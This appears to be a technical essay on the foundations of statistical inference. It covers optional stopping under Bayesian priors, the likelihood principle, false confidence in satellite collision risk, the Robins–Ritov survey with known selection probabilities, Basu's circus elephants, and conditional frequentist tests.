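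The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians, and he supported the argument with simulations. In one example, the null hypothesis is that a normal mean μ is zero, and the alternative is that μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rouder simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, stopping each one when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with any given posterior odds, the alternative was true about as often as those odds implied. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (De Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated and extended Rouder's work.

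For this prior the Bayes factor against zero is

exp(n z² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1),

where z is the standardized mean after n observations. A z of 1.96 gives 1.7 after 10 observations, 0.67 after 100 and 0.22 after 1,000. A researcher who samples until z reaches 1.96, and succeeds only after 1,000 observations, has therefore collected evidence for μ = 0 by 4.6 to 1. The 1/k bound on misleading likelihood ratios also applies to this Bayes factor.

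### When the true values do not follow the prior

Rouder drew the true means from the same prior that he used in the analysis. Suppose instead that half the effects in a field are zero and the other half are 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers in the field use his prior, under which effects larger than 0.1 are much more common. With 25 planned observations, a Bayes factor of 10 or more against zero arises in about 0.4% of studies with no effect and 1% of studies with a real one. The odds that such a result reflects a real effect are a little better than 2 to 1, but every researcher who obtained one calculated odds of at least 10 to 1.

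De Heide and Grünwald found that optional stopping makes this problem worse. They simulated a Bayesian t-test of whether a new fertilizer changes the average height of wheat from its usual 1 metre. The prior for the effect was a Cauchy distribution, a common default with a high probability of extreme values, but the true average with the fertilizer was always 1.3 metres. When every experiment had a fixed number of observations, the calculated odds were slightly wrong. When experiments stopped on reaching odds of 10 to 1, the odds calculated in those that stopped early were on average much too high.

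De Heide and Grünwald doubt that many users of default priors really believe them, though a Bayesian might reply that she does. If corn normally grows to 2 metres, a standard Cauchy prior on the effect in metres gives a probability of about 5% that a new fertilizer adds at least 6 metres. They also offered a bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the Jeffreys prior for a coin's probability of heads, θ, which favours extreme biases. The bet wins 11 cents if θ is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 and loses 100 cents if θ is between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believes the prior should accept the bet, but most of them refused it.

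They conclude that only a Bayesian whose prior adequately represents her beliefs can fully rely on calibration under optional stopping. Even she has reason to check her conclusions under nearby priors, since Savage himself wrote that "an aura of vagueness" attaches to many judgments of personal probability. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) similarly describes the Bayesian guarantee as coherence given the prior, which is only as good as the prior and the model.

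For some unknown quantities, calibration does not depend on the true value. In the t-test, researchers usually give the unknown standard deviation σ a prior proportional to 1/σ. Multiplying every observation by the same number then leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, so its distribution does not depend on the true σ. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that calibration and the limit on Type I errors hold for every σ, provided that the stopping rule does not depend on the scale of the data. A researcher may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, for example, but not when the sum of the squared observations reaches a fixed value. The effect size must still follow its prior for the posterior odds to be calibrated.

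### Sampling until the conclusion is false

Armitage's 1959 objection concerned a uniform prior on a normal mean. With this prior, the 95% posterior interval is the same as the usual confidence interval. If the true mean is zero, a researcher who keeps sampling is therefore certain to eventually obtain an interval that excludes zero, yet the posterior probability that the mean lies in that interval is still 95%.

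A uniform prior over the whole line is improper, meaning that its total is infinite and it is not a probability distribution. With a proper prior, no experiment can be certain to raise the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose the prior probability of a hypothesis is p. Before the data arrive, the expected value of its posterior probability is also p, whatever the stopping rule, so a chance of an increase must come with a chance of a decrease. It also follows that the posterior probability has at most a p/q chance of ever reaching q. If the hypothesis is false, the limit is

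p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)),

averaged over the ways in which it can be false. For a hypothesis that starts at 50%, the chance of reaching 95% when it is false is at most 1 in 19.

The proof requires countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Treating the uniform prior as a probability distribution, with probability 1 for the whole line and zero for every finite interval, breaks this rule, because intervals of length 1 cover the line and their probabilities add up to zero. It also makes it certain in advance that the data will raise the probability of some hypotheses. The hypothesis that μ lies between −1 and 1 starts with probability zero, and any single observation gives it a positive probability.

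A proper prior only partly solves Armitage's problem. With Rouder's normal prior on μ, the 95% interval excludes zero once z is more than 1.96√(1 + 1/n) from zero, and a researcher who keeps sampling indefinitely will still reach that cutoff when μ is zero. This is consistent with the theorem because a smooth prior assigns no probability to the exact value zero. The intervals still contain the true mean 95% of the time when averaged over means drawn from the prior, and the failures are concentrated among means close to zero.

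Someone who thinks μ might be exactly zero should give that value a positive prior probability. If that probability is 50% and μ really is zero, the chance that the posterior probability of zero ever falls to 5% is at most 1 in 19. After 1,000 observations with z just past 1.96, the smooth prior gives a 95% interval that excludes zero, while the prior with 50% on zero gives zero a posterior probability of about 82%. Protection against optional stopping therefore extends only to hypotheses that the prior gives positive probability, which supports Cox's complaint that choosing a smooth prior partly settles the question.

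### False confidence

The same weakness can appear in an experiment with no optional stopping. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examined how satellite operators estimate the risk of collision. Tracking data give an estimated displacement between two satellites at their closest approach, with a normally distributed error. In the simplest case, the error has standard deviation S in both directions of a plane, and the satellites collide if their true distance is less than their combined size R. With a uniform prior over the plane, the posterior probability of a collision is highest when the estimated distance is zero, and even then it is only

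1 − exp(−R² / (2S²)).

If S is ten times R, the calculated probability of a collision cannot exceed 0.5%. The operator will therefore always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss, even if they are about to collide. Ratios of S to R above ten are common, because the satellites measure a few metres and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres. Less accurate tracking data can make a collision look less probable, which engineers call probability dilution.

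Operators know that the probabilities are small and respond to low values. A group at NASA treated anything above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that, for satellites heading straight for each other, this threshold would detect the danger 91% of the time if S is ten times R and 65% if S is twenty times R. It would never detect the danger once S is more than about 34 times R.

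They then proved a general theorem that applies to any posterior with a bounded density. For any true parameter value and any two probabilities below 1, such as 99% and 95%, some false hypothesis will receive a posterior probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of experiments. One such hypothesis is that the parameter lies outside a small enough region around its true value. The posterior assigns that region very little probability, so the false hypothesis receives nearly all of it.

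With a uniform prior and 12 tosses, one such hypothesis is that θ differs from 1/2 by more than 0.001. Its posterior probability is at least 99.4% whatever the number of heads, even if the coin is exactly fair. But its prior probability was already 99.8%, so the tosses can have raised it only very slightly, if at all, and few people would feel misled. Anyone who thinks the coin may well be exactly fair would use the prior with half its probability at 1/2. The posterior then has no density, so the theorem does not apply.

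According to *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023), most statisticians have dismissed the theorem, apparently because they think it affects only trivial hypotheses. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) accepts that the existence of affected hypotheses may not be serious in itself, but argues that not knowing which ones they are is dangerous. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) adds that a hypothesis covering few parameter values can still be true, so its size is no reason to accept unreliable answers about it. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) gives a partial answer. Roughly, the affected hypotheses are those stating that the parameter lies outside some convex region (one without dents or holes), such as "The satellites will miss each other."

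Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, show that the effect can be large for nonlinear combinations of several parameters. They drew 100 observations from each of two normal distributions with means 0.1 and 0.01 and standard deviation 1, and estimated the ratio of the means, which is 10. In more than 80% of simulated data sets, the posterior gave at least 95% probability to the false claim that the ratio lies outside the range from 6 to 14. The data contain little information about the ratio because the second mean is so close to zero, yet the posterior makes it look nearly certain that the ratio is outside a range that contains its true value.

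The satellite problem is also nonlinear, since distance is the square root of a sum of squares. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, blame the combination of a vague prior and a nonlinear question. A uniform prior over the plane favours large distances. The ring between 100 and 101 metres gets 201 times the prior weight of the disc within 1 metre, because its area is 201 times as large. They recommend a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but comes from the sampling distribution of the estimated distance. In their simulations the satellites were 1.99 units apart, and any distance below 2.00 meant a collision. The posterior probability of a miss rose as the data became noisier, while the confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of data sets.

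Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that this works only for one-sided claims, such as that the distance is above some value. When the true distance was 2, the same confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They are right about this, and their example shows that false confidence does not come only from obeying the LP, because a confidence distribution has the same defect even though it depends on the sampling model, as a p-value does. They propose using measures of support, such as possibility measures, that don't require the support for a claim and for its negation to add up to 1.

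The strongest defence of the small collision probabilities is that collisions are rare. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare the problem to two cars in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, even though nobody knows where either one is. The authors accept that a low probability of this kind does not show that a satellite is safe, but they think an operator should move a satellite only when there is good evidence of danger.

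Balch and colleagues instead propose moving a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap, which limits the chance of missing a real collision. Using NASA's records, Hejduk and Snow (2024) estimated in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that, for satellites at 600 to 800 kilometres, a version of this rule would flag 75 to 90 events per spacecraft each year, compared with one or two under the current threshold of 1 in 10,000. That is a serious objection to the rule, but it does not make the posterior probabilities accurate. They would be calibrated if real encounters followed the uniform prior, but nobody chose that prior by studying encounters. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn that adding up these probabilities may not give the expected long-run frequency of collisions.

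### Default priors that depend on the stopping rule

Many Bayesians use default priors because they have no firm opinion to express. The Jeffreys prior is the best known. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which makes the conclusions the same whether one describes the coin by θ or by, say, the odds of heads. But the Fisher information is an average over the outcomes the experiment could have had, so it depends on the stopping rule:

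| | 12-toss plan | Third-tail plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 12 / (θ(1−θ)) | 3 / (θ(1−θ)²) |
| Jeffreys prior, up to a constant | θ^(−1/2) (1−θ)^(−1/2) | θ^(−1/2) (1−θ)^(−1) |
| Posterior probability that θ is 1/2 or less | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| Bayes factor against a fair coin | 1.08 | undefined |

The twelve tosses now lead to different posteriors under the two plans, which violates the LP. The violation comes from the change in the prior, not from Bayes' theorem, because the likelihood functions are still proportional. The Bayes factor is undefined under the third-tail plan because the prior for that plan is improper. Its total is infinite, so one can multiply it by any constant, and the Bayes factor changes by the same factor.

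De Heide and Grünwald describe a similar problem in regression, where a popular default prior depends on the values at which the researcher takes measurements. Suppose she plans to test 20 doses of a fertilizer on two pots each, and looks at the results after 23 pots. She could use the prior for 23 pots or the one for 40, and they give different answers. If the prior changes whenever the experiment grows, it cannot describe what she believed before the experiment began. Rouder's simulation can't be run in that case, because it has to draw the true values from the prior, and nobody knows which prior to use until the experiment has stopped.

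A Bayesian can avoid this by using the same prior under every plan, as with the uniform prior on the coin. She then satisfies the LP but gives up the reason for using the Jeffreys rule, and has to defend her choice of prior in some other way.

### Error rates in Bayesian practice

Most statisticians who develop Bayesian methods now check how those methods perform when the true parameter is fixed. In *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian—frequentist via media*, Martin (2023) found that 37 of the 45 papers in the 2022 volume of *Bayesian Analysis* gave significant attention to such frequentist performance. He points out that choosing a method for its frequentist performance violates the likelihood principle, because that performance depends on data that nobody observed.

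These checks can also support Bayesian methods. De Heide and Grünwald cite 2017 simulations by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues, who used a Bayesian t-test that stopped once the odds favored either hypothesis strongly enough. When the thresholds were set to meet given error rates, the test needed considerably fewer observations on average than a standard t-test with the same error rates.

Hendriksen and colleagues think calibration over the prior may be enough for exploratory research. For a trial that decides whether a medicine goes on sale, they expect most researchers to want a limit on Type I errors that holds for every distribution in the null hypothesis. The US Food and Drug Administration took a similar view in its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, which recommends that sponsors report the Type I error rate of their planned analysis.

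Suppose a sponsor uses a uniform prior for the effect of a treatment and will declare success if the posterior probability of a benefit reaches 0.975. If the treatment has no effect, the chance of a false success is 2.5% with one analysis and about 7% with five. To keep it at 2.5% with five analyses, the sponsor has to require a posterior probability of about 0.992 at each one. In Pocock's lymphoma example, where the p-value was 0.039, the posterior probability that the more successful combination was better would be about 0.98, which is high enough if the organizers planned one analysis but not if they planned five. The posterior still satisfies the LP, but the regulator's decision does not, because it depends on how many analyses were planned.

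## Can the likelihood discard information that a reliable method needs?

The likelihood function also leaves out parts of a study's design other than the stopping rule. In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example with a fixed sample size, in which the investigators choose the probability of observing each person's outcome. Under the likelihood principle, those probabilities are irrelevant once the data are in. Yet a simple estimate that uses them is accurate whatever the truth is, while any estimate that ignores them can be badly wrong, however large the sample.

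### A survey with known selection probabilities

Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give the example of a university that surveys its students about their academic interests. A statistician wants to use the survey to estimate the proportion of students who are firstborn children. The university has a long record x on every student, and the survey office uses it to set the probability π(x) of selecting that student. The statistician knows π(x) but not θ(x), the probability that a student with record x is firstborn. She wants to estimate ψ, the average of θ(x) over all the students.

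A selected student contributes π(x)θ(x) to the likelihood if firstborn and π(x)(1−θ(x)) if not. An unselected student contributes 1−π(x). Since every π(x) is known, the factors π(x) and 1−π(x) are constants. Dropping them reduces the likelihood function to a product over the selected students, with a factor of θ(x) for each firstborn and 1−θ(x) for each of the others.

The usual frequentist estimate does use the selection probabilities. It counts each selected firstborn student 1/π(x) times and divides the total by n, the number of students. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and the estimate is named after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who proposed it in 1952. A firstborn student whom the office had a 1/4 chance of selecting counts as four, to make up for the three similar students it probably missed. On average, a student with record x adds π(x) · θ(x) · 1/π(x)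 = θ(x) to the total, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is ψ.

It also comes with a guarantee. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, show that if no selection probability is below δ, the estimate is within

√( ln(2/α) / (2nδ²) )

of ψ with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the function θ(x) may be. With 8,000 students and δ = 1/4, that is a margin of 0.061 at the 95% level.

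### Why ignoring the probabilities fails

Ritov and colleagues prove the failure with two cases, illustrated here with numbers. Half of the 8,000 students have a selection probability of 3/4 and half have 1/4, in a pattern with no visible relation to their records. In case A, every student has a 5/8 chance of being firstborn. In case B, each student's chance of being firstborn happens to equal their selection probability, so ψ is 1/2. The table gives the expected counts.

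| | Selection probability 3/4 | Selection probability 1/4 | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Selected | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Selected and firstborn, case A | 1,875 | 625 | 2,500 |
| Selected and firstborn, case B | 2,250 | 250 | 2,500 |

Inverse weighting gives the correct value in both cases, (1,875 × 4/3 + 625 × 4)/8,000 = 5/8 in case A and (2,250 × 4/3 + 250 × 4)/8,000 = 1/2 in case B.

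Suppose the statistician has to give an estimate before the office tells her which students had which probability. In both cases, as far as she can tell, each student had a 1/2 chance of selection, and each selected student had a 5/8 chance of being firstborn. The records don't help, because no two are alike. Any estimate she chooses has the same distribution in both cases, so in at least one of them it will miss ψ by 1/16 or more at least half the time. Then the office reveals the probabilities. Under the LP she cannot change her answer, because the probabilities are only constant factors in the likelihood.

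More students would not help if their records were equally varied. Robins and Ritov proved in general that no estimate that ignores π(x) is uniformly consistent, which means no sample size is large enough to make it accurate for every possible θ(x). According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Wasserman concluded from this in 2000 that any procedure with good frequentist properties must violate the LP in this problem.

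### Bayesian replies that leave the probabilities out

One reply is that students with similar records probably have similar chances of being firstborn, so the selected students are informative about the others. The economist Christopher Sims, the Nobel laureate in the title of Robins and Wasserman's essay, pointed out that the likelihood is uninformative only because nobody has assumed that θ(x) is smooth in this way. Ritov and colleagues agree that if θ(x) follows a simple formula with a few unknown coefficients, a Bayesian estimate will be better than inverse weighting. But if a record consists of 300 yes-or-no entries, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible records, and hardly any student has a record similar to another's. Robins and Wasserman argue that for the selected students to be informative about the others, θ(x) would have to be so smooth that assuming it introduces a large bias.

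Another reply is to treat the students as exchangeable, so that each one's θ(x) comes from a common distribution that the data help to estimate. In 2010 Longhai Li proposed an estimate of this kind that is very nearly the proportion of firstborns among the selected students, the obvious estimate when everyone has the same chance of selection. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, compared it with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate in simulations with samples of 100 and selection probabilities as low as 0.01. When θ and π were unrelated, Li's estimate had a mean squared error of 0.0048, about a fifth of the 0.0227 for Horvitz–Thompson.

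When θ and π are related, Li's estimate is biased, and the bias does not shrink as the sample grows. Datta and Polson show that the bias approaches the covariance of θ and π divided by the average selection probability. In case B this is (1/16)/(1/2) = 1/8, so the estimate approaches 5/8 when the truth is 1/2.

A Bayesian might answer that case B is very improbable, because the survey office knows nothing about birth order and there is no reason for its probabilities to match. Stefan Harmeling and Marc Toussaint made this argument in 2007, saying that θ and π are very unlikely to be correlated by accident if they are chosen independently. Ritov and colleagues reply that independent quantities often are correlated when each has a hidden structure. For example, two independent random walks tend to drift up or down over long stretches, and the correlation between them is almost equally likely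 to fall anywhere in most of the range from −1 to 1.

Linero's *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) shows how strong the assumption is. If the prior treats the chances of 8,000 students as independent of one another and of π, the correlation between θ and π has a standard deviation of only about 0.011. Someone who adopts this prior to express ignorance is almost certain, before seeing any data, that the correlation is between −0.035 and 0.035. The data cannot correct this belief, because the likelihood function gives no weight to the students who were left out.

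Her answers will still be right on average over her prior, like the calibrated posteriors of the previous section. Ritov and colleagues prove more generally that wherever a uniformly accurate estimate exists, the posterior is equally accurate for a set of parameter values with prior probability 1. They add that in high dimensions the remaining values can include many that nobody would seriously rule out, even though their total prior probability is zero.

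### Priors that depend on the selection probabilities

Sims also proposed dividing the range of selection probabilities into segments and estimating a separate average of θ in each. In case B, the proportions of firstborns among those selected are 2,250/3,000 and 250/1,000. The two groups were equally large before selection, so the estimate is the average of 3/4 and 1/4, which is 1/2, the correct value. This works even when every student has a different selection probability, if the segments are narrow. Students in the same segment then have nearly the same chance of selection, so those selected are close to a random sample of the segment. *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem* (Harmeling and Toussaint, 2007) also derives likelihood-based estimates that use the known probabilities and come very close to the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

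Ritov and colleagues construct a prior that reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate even more directly. It makes each student's expected chance of being firstborn

e^(τ/π(x)) / (1 + e^(τ/π(x))),

with a single unknown number τ. Fitting τ to the data forces the average of these chances to agree with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. In case B the fitted τ is zero, which gives the correct overall proportion of 1/2. But it also gives 1/2 for each group of students, when the true figures are 3/4 and 1/4. A Bayesian who uses this prior gets the right answer to one question and wrong answers to others that she might ask next.

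Robins and Wasserman call such constructions "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would bother with them when the frequentist estimate is already available. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, argues that these priors do not express beliefs. An honest Bayesian might suspect a weak relation between θ and π, but would not consider every possible relation equally plausible. Even a weak relation causes trouble, because the bias becomes as large as the random error once the correlation is of the order of 1/√n. These objections are convincing against the prior with a single τ, but less convincing against Sims's segments, because someone who doesn't know how the office chose its probabilities can reasonably refuse to assume that they are unrelated to birth order.

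Whether a prior tied to the design obeys the LP depends on why it is tied. Suppose a different office, using different selection probabilities, had selected the same students and obtained the same answers. The two likelihood functions would be proportional, but Sims's method would give a different estimate. If the prior changed only to secure good error rates, the method violates the LP, as do default priors that depend on the stopping rule. But if the person who set the probabilities knew something about the outcome, the probabilities are themselves data. A Bayesian who learns from them obeys the LP, because her likelihood function includes them.

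Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014), in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*, argue that this second justification can be removed. An epidemiologist studies heart attacks and oversamples patients whom he thinks are at high risk. The world's leading heart expert analyses his data. She expects his selection probabilities to be correlated with the true risks, because he has read the literature. But they reflect only a non-expert's opinion, so learning them does not change her beliefs about any patient's risk. The same would hold for any Bayesian who first questioned the epidemiologist until he had nothing more to tell her about those risks. Her prior would then be independent of π, and her posterior would not depend on it.

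They suggest a compromise in which the Bayesian receives only each patient's weighted outcome, which is 1/π(x) for a selected patient who had a heart attack and zero for everyone else. Sims had made a similar proposal. The likelihood function for these reduced data does contain information about the average, but Robins and Wasserman find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away, and the LP gives her no reason to. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) more radically explores ways to include the weights in "post-Bayesian" methods, which replace the standard updating rule. One such method, the Bayesian bootstrap, repeatedly gives the observations random weights and maximizes the reweighted likelihood. Once the selection probabilities enter those weights, the conclusion depends on more than the likelihood function, so this approach also gives up the LP.

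### Basu's elephants

In 1971 the statistician Debabrata Basu, who defended the LP, published a story, reprinted in *The Circus Example*, that makes inverse weighting look ridiculous. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but has time to weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, who was of average weight three years ago, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, so they agree to select Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4900. The draw selects Sambo. The owner still wants to multiply by 50, but the statistician tells him that the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's weight is 100/99 times Sambo's. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

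Suppose that Sambo weighs 4 tonnes and the others weigh 196 tonnes in total. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes 99% of the time and averages 19,600 tonnes the rest of the time. Since 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600 = 200, the estimate is unbiased, although it can never be near the true total of 200 tonnes.

The story shows that unbiasedness is worth little on its own, but it doesn't show that selection probabilities are irrelevant. In his comments on Basu's paper, Jaroslav Hájek proposed dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the sampling weights instead of by the known population size. With one elephant, the sampling weight cancels, and the estimated total is 50 times that elephant's weight, whichever elephant is selected. Hájek also showed how to use earlier measurements by multiplying the herd's old total by the ratio of the selected elephant's new weight to its old one. His first correction would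 barely change the estimate in the student survey, because the selected students' sampling weights already add up to about 8,000.

The story is also consistent with the guarantee for the student survey, whose margin of error is proportional to 1/δ. To guarantee a margin of 0.05, the formula requires about 12,000 students if the smallest selection probability, δ, is 1/4, but about 18 billion if it is 1/4900. Datta and Polson make the related point that Robins and Ritov's example needs a lower limit on the selection probabilities to keep the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from behaving as it does in the circus story.

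### The flat likelihood

Both examples depend on a fact about surveys that V. P. Godambe pointed out in the 1960s. When the weight of every elephant is an unknown parameter, the likelihood function is flat over all the herds that fit the observation. The probability of selecting Sambo and finding that he weighs 4 tonnes is 0.99 for every herd in which he weighs 4 tonnes, and zero for every other herd. A herd whose other elephants weigh 1 tonne each therefore has exactly the same likelihood as one whose other elephants weigh 6 tonnes each.

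Anyone who obeys the LP must therefore base all conclusions about the unweighed elephants on something other than the likelihood function. The circus owner can do this because he knows that Sambo used to be average and that elephants in a herd are broadly alike. This knowledge makes his estimate of 200 tonnes sensible, whether or not he accepts the LP. The statistician at the university has no comparable knowledge about birth order. She can instead use the random selection to relate the students she observed to those she did not, but the likelihood function omits this information.

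She can still obey the LP and be reliable if she reports only the range of proportions that the data leave possible. Of the 8,000 students, 2,500 are known to be firstborn and 4,000 were not selected, so the proportion of firstborns must lie between 2,500/8,000 and 6,500/8,000, or 0.31 and 0.81. This range requires no prior or selection probabilities, and it always contains the true proportion. But it is about four times as wide as the 95% interval from inverse weighting, and it would be just as wide in a university with a million students if half of them were again left out.

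## Can error rates be made to depend on the data actually observed?

In Cox's example, the scientist reports the error rate of the instrument she used and ignores the other instrument. Conditional frequentists extend this idea to problems where no coin toss selected the experiment. They calculate how often a method goes wrong, but only among outcomes that resemble the one observed. When they test one fully specified hypothesis against another, they can obtain an error rate that equals a Bayesian posterior probability and hardly depends on the stopping rule. Their main difficulty is deciding which outcomes count as similar.

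### When the data reveal how reliable an interval is

Suppose two independent observations are uniformly distributed on an interval of length 1 centred on an unknown θ. The interval between them is a 50% confidence interval for θ, because they fall on opposite sides of θ half the time. But if they are more than 1/2 apart, they must be on opposite sides, because neither can be more than 1/2 from θ. The interval between them then certainly contains θ, so reporting 50% confidence would be absurd.

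Among pairs of observations a distance r apart, the coverage is r/(1−r) if r is at most 1/2, and 1 if r is larger. For observations 0.1 apart, it is 11%. A quarter of all pairs lie more than 1/2 apart. Coverage averages 1/3 over the remaining three quarters, so coverage over all pairs is 1/2.

A relevant subset is a set of outcomes on which the coverage differs from the stated figure by at least some fixed amount, in the same direction for every θ. Robert Buehler studied such sets in 1959 as opportunities for a gambler. Here, someone who bet against the interval at even odds whenever the observations were less than 1/2 apart would win two thirds of the bets, whatever θ was.

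Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, gives a simpler example. Each of two readings is θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. If the readings differ, their average is θ. If they agree, subtracting 1 from the shared value gives θ half the time. Estimating θ this way is right 75% of the time overall, but anyone who has seen the readings knows whether the relevant figure is 100% or 50%.

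Jack Kiefer developed a general theory of conditional confidence in 1977. Under this theory, a statistician divides the possible outcomes into groups before collecting data, then reports the method's success rate within the group that contains the actual outcome. These reports average to the overall success rate, so they keep the frequentist guarantee. Kiefer allowed any grouping, whether or not it came from an ancillary statistic. If the groups are too broad, the report hides differences in reliability. If every outcome has its own group, the method is either right or wrong in each one, depending on the unknown θ. Kiefer's theory did not determine which grouping to use, and in 1993 Erich Lehmann still considered that choice the most difficult issue in combining the theories of testing.

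### A test between two simple hypotheses

Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994), in *A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test*, proposed a grouping for tests between two simple hypotheses. Wolpert, in *Testing Simple Hypotheses*, explains it with four normal observations whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean is either −1, the null hypothesis, or +1. The ordinary test rejects −1 if the average is positive, with an error rate of about 2.3%. It gives the same error rate for an average of 0.1, which is weak evidence, as for an average of 1.0, which favours +1 by about 3,000 to 1.

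The conditional test groups averages that are equally far from zero. If the true mean is −1 and the observed average is either 0.1 or −0.1, the average has a 31% chance of being 0.1, so the error rate for rejecting −1 after an average of 0.1 is 31%. For an average of 1.0, the same calculation gives 0.03%.

Most problems lack this symmetry, so the general test pairs outcomes by their probabilities. Let B be the likelihood ratio of the null hypothesis to the alternative, so small values of B are evidence against the null.

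1. Pair each low value b with a high value b′, chosen so that the chance of B ≤ b under the rival equals the chance of B > b′ under the null. This shared probability is the conditioning statistic, S.
2. Reject the null if the observed B is the lower member of its pair, and accept it if B is the higher member.
3. Report how often that decision is wrong among outcomes in the same pair.

For continuous data, the error rate has a simple formula. Consider a narrow range of S with width ds. By construction, the lower members of these pairs have probability ds under the rival. The null makes them b times as probable, so their probability under the null is b·ds. The higher members have probability ds under the null, again by construction. If the null is true, the chance of rejecting it within the pair is therefore

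b·ds / (b·ds + ds) = b/(1 + b).

The conditional Type I error rate is B/(1+B), which equals the posterior probability of the null if both hypotheses were equally probable beforehand. The conditional error rate for wrongly accepting the null is 1/(1+B).

The 1994 test makes no decision when both members of a pair favour the same hypothesis, because it would otherwise accept, for one of them, the hypothesis that the data count against. The stopping rule affects which outcomes fall in this no-decision region, but not the formula for the error rate.

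For the twelve tosses, with θ = 1/2 as the null and θ = 3/4 as the rival, B is 1/4.8, or 0.21, and the conditional error is 0.17. The table shows how the two plans arrive at this figure. A coin produces only a few outcomes, so the pairing has to divide some of them at random. (Dass, in *Unified Bayesian and conditional frequentist testing procedures*, extends the test to discrete data of this kind.)

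| | 12-toss plan | Third-tail plan |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcome | 9 heads | Third tail on toss 12 |
| Its probability for a fair coin | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| Outcomes paired with it | Nearly all cases of 6 heads, a fifth of those of 7 heads | A third of the cases in which the third tail comes on toss 5 |
| Their probability for a fair coin | 0.258 | 0.065 |
| Conditional Type I error | 0.17 | 0.17 |

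The data are outside the no-decision region under both plans. With 12 planned tosses, that region contains only some of the cases of 8 heads. When tossing stops at the third tail, it contains all the cases in which that tail comes on toss 8 and most of those in which it comes on toss 7. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair under both plans, with a reported error of 0.17, although the p-values are 0.073 for the first plan and 0.033 for the second.

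The reported error is also valid. If the null is true, the chance of rejecting it with a reported error of α or less is at most α, because the report gives the correct error rate within every pair.

### How far the stopping rule still matters

Wolpert argues that a reader can use this test without knowing the stopping rule. In his example, the reader knows only that investigators wanted to test a mean of 0 against a mean of 1 and stopped after 20 normal observations with an average of 0.7. (He prints the average as −0.7, but his result requires 0.7.) B and the conditional error are then both 0.018 to three decimal places.

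This is very nearly right. But if a researcher samples for as long as it takes for the data to favour the rival by 20 to 1, her chance of reaching that ratio when the null is true can be almost 1/20, while the test's reported error is 1/21. The no-decision region has to account for the difference, and a reader who does not know the plan cannot tell whether the result falls in that region. By the bound on misleading likelihood ratios, B itself is a valid score under any stopping rule. The safe figure for the coin is therefore 0.21, which is not much higher than 0.17.

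Berger later simplified the test by dropping the no-decision region. His version calculates a p-value for each hypothesis, tested against the other, and rejects the null if its p-value is no larger than the rival's. Suppose a coin gives 5 heads and 3 tails, with a tail on the last toss. The test accepts the fair coin with a reported error of 0.49 if the plan was to toss 8 times, but rejects it with a reported error of 0.51 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. Berger concedes "a slight violation of the likelihood principle" but says it has little practical importance, because such high error rates show that the data are inconclusive. This seems right, as long as people read the error rate as well as the decision.

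### Composite hypotheses need a prior

Berger, Boukai and Wang extended the test in 1997 to a simple null with a composite alternative. B is now the probability of the data under the null divided by their prior-weighted average probability under the alternative. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, the conditional Type I error for a fair coin is 0.41 under both plans, compared with 0.17 when θ = 3/4 was the only alternative. For ten normal observations with z = 2.3, the p-value is 0.021, but the conditional error is 0.28 with a conventional Cauchy prior on the mean.

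These Type I errors are real frequencies, calculated under the null alone. The prior determines which outcomes the test groups together, so 0.17 and 0.41 are correct error rates for different groupings. But the chance of wrongly accepting the null now depends on the true value of θ. Only its average over θ, weighted by the posterior probabilities under the alternative, equals 1/(1+B).

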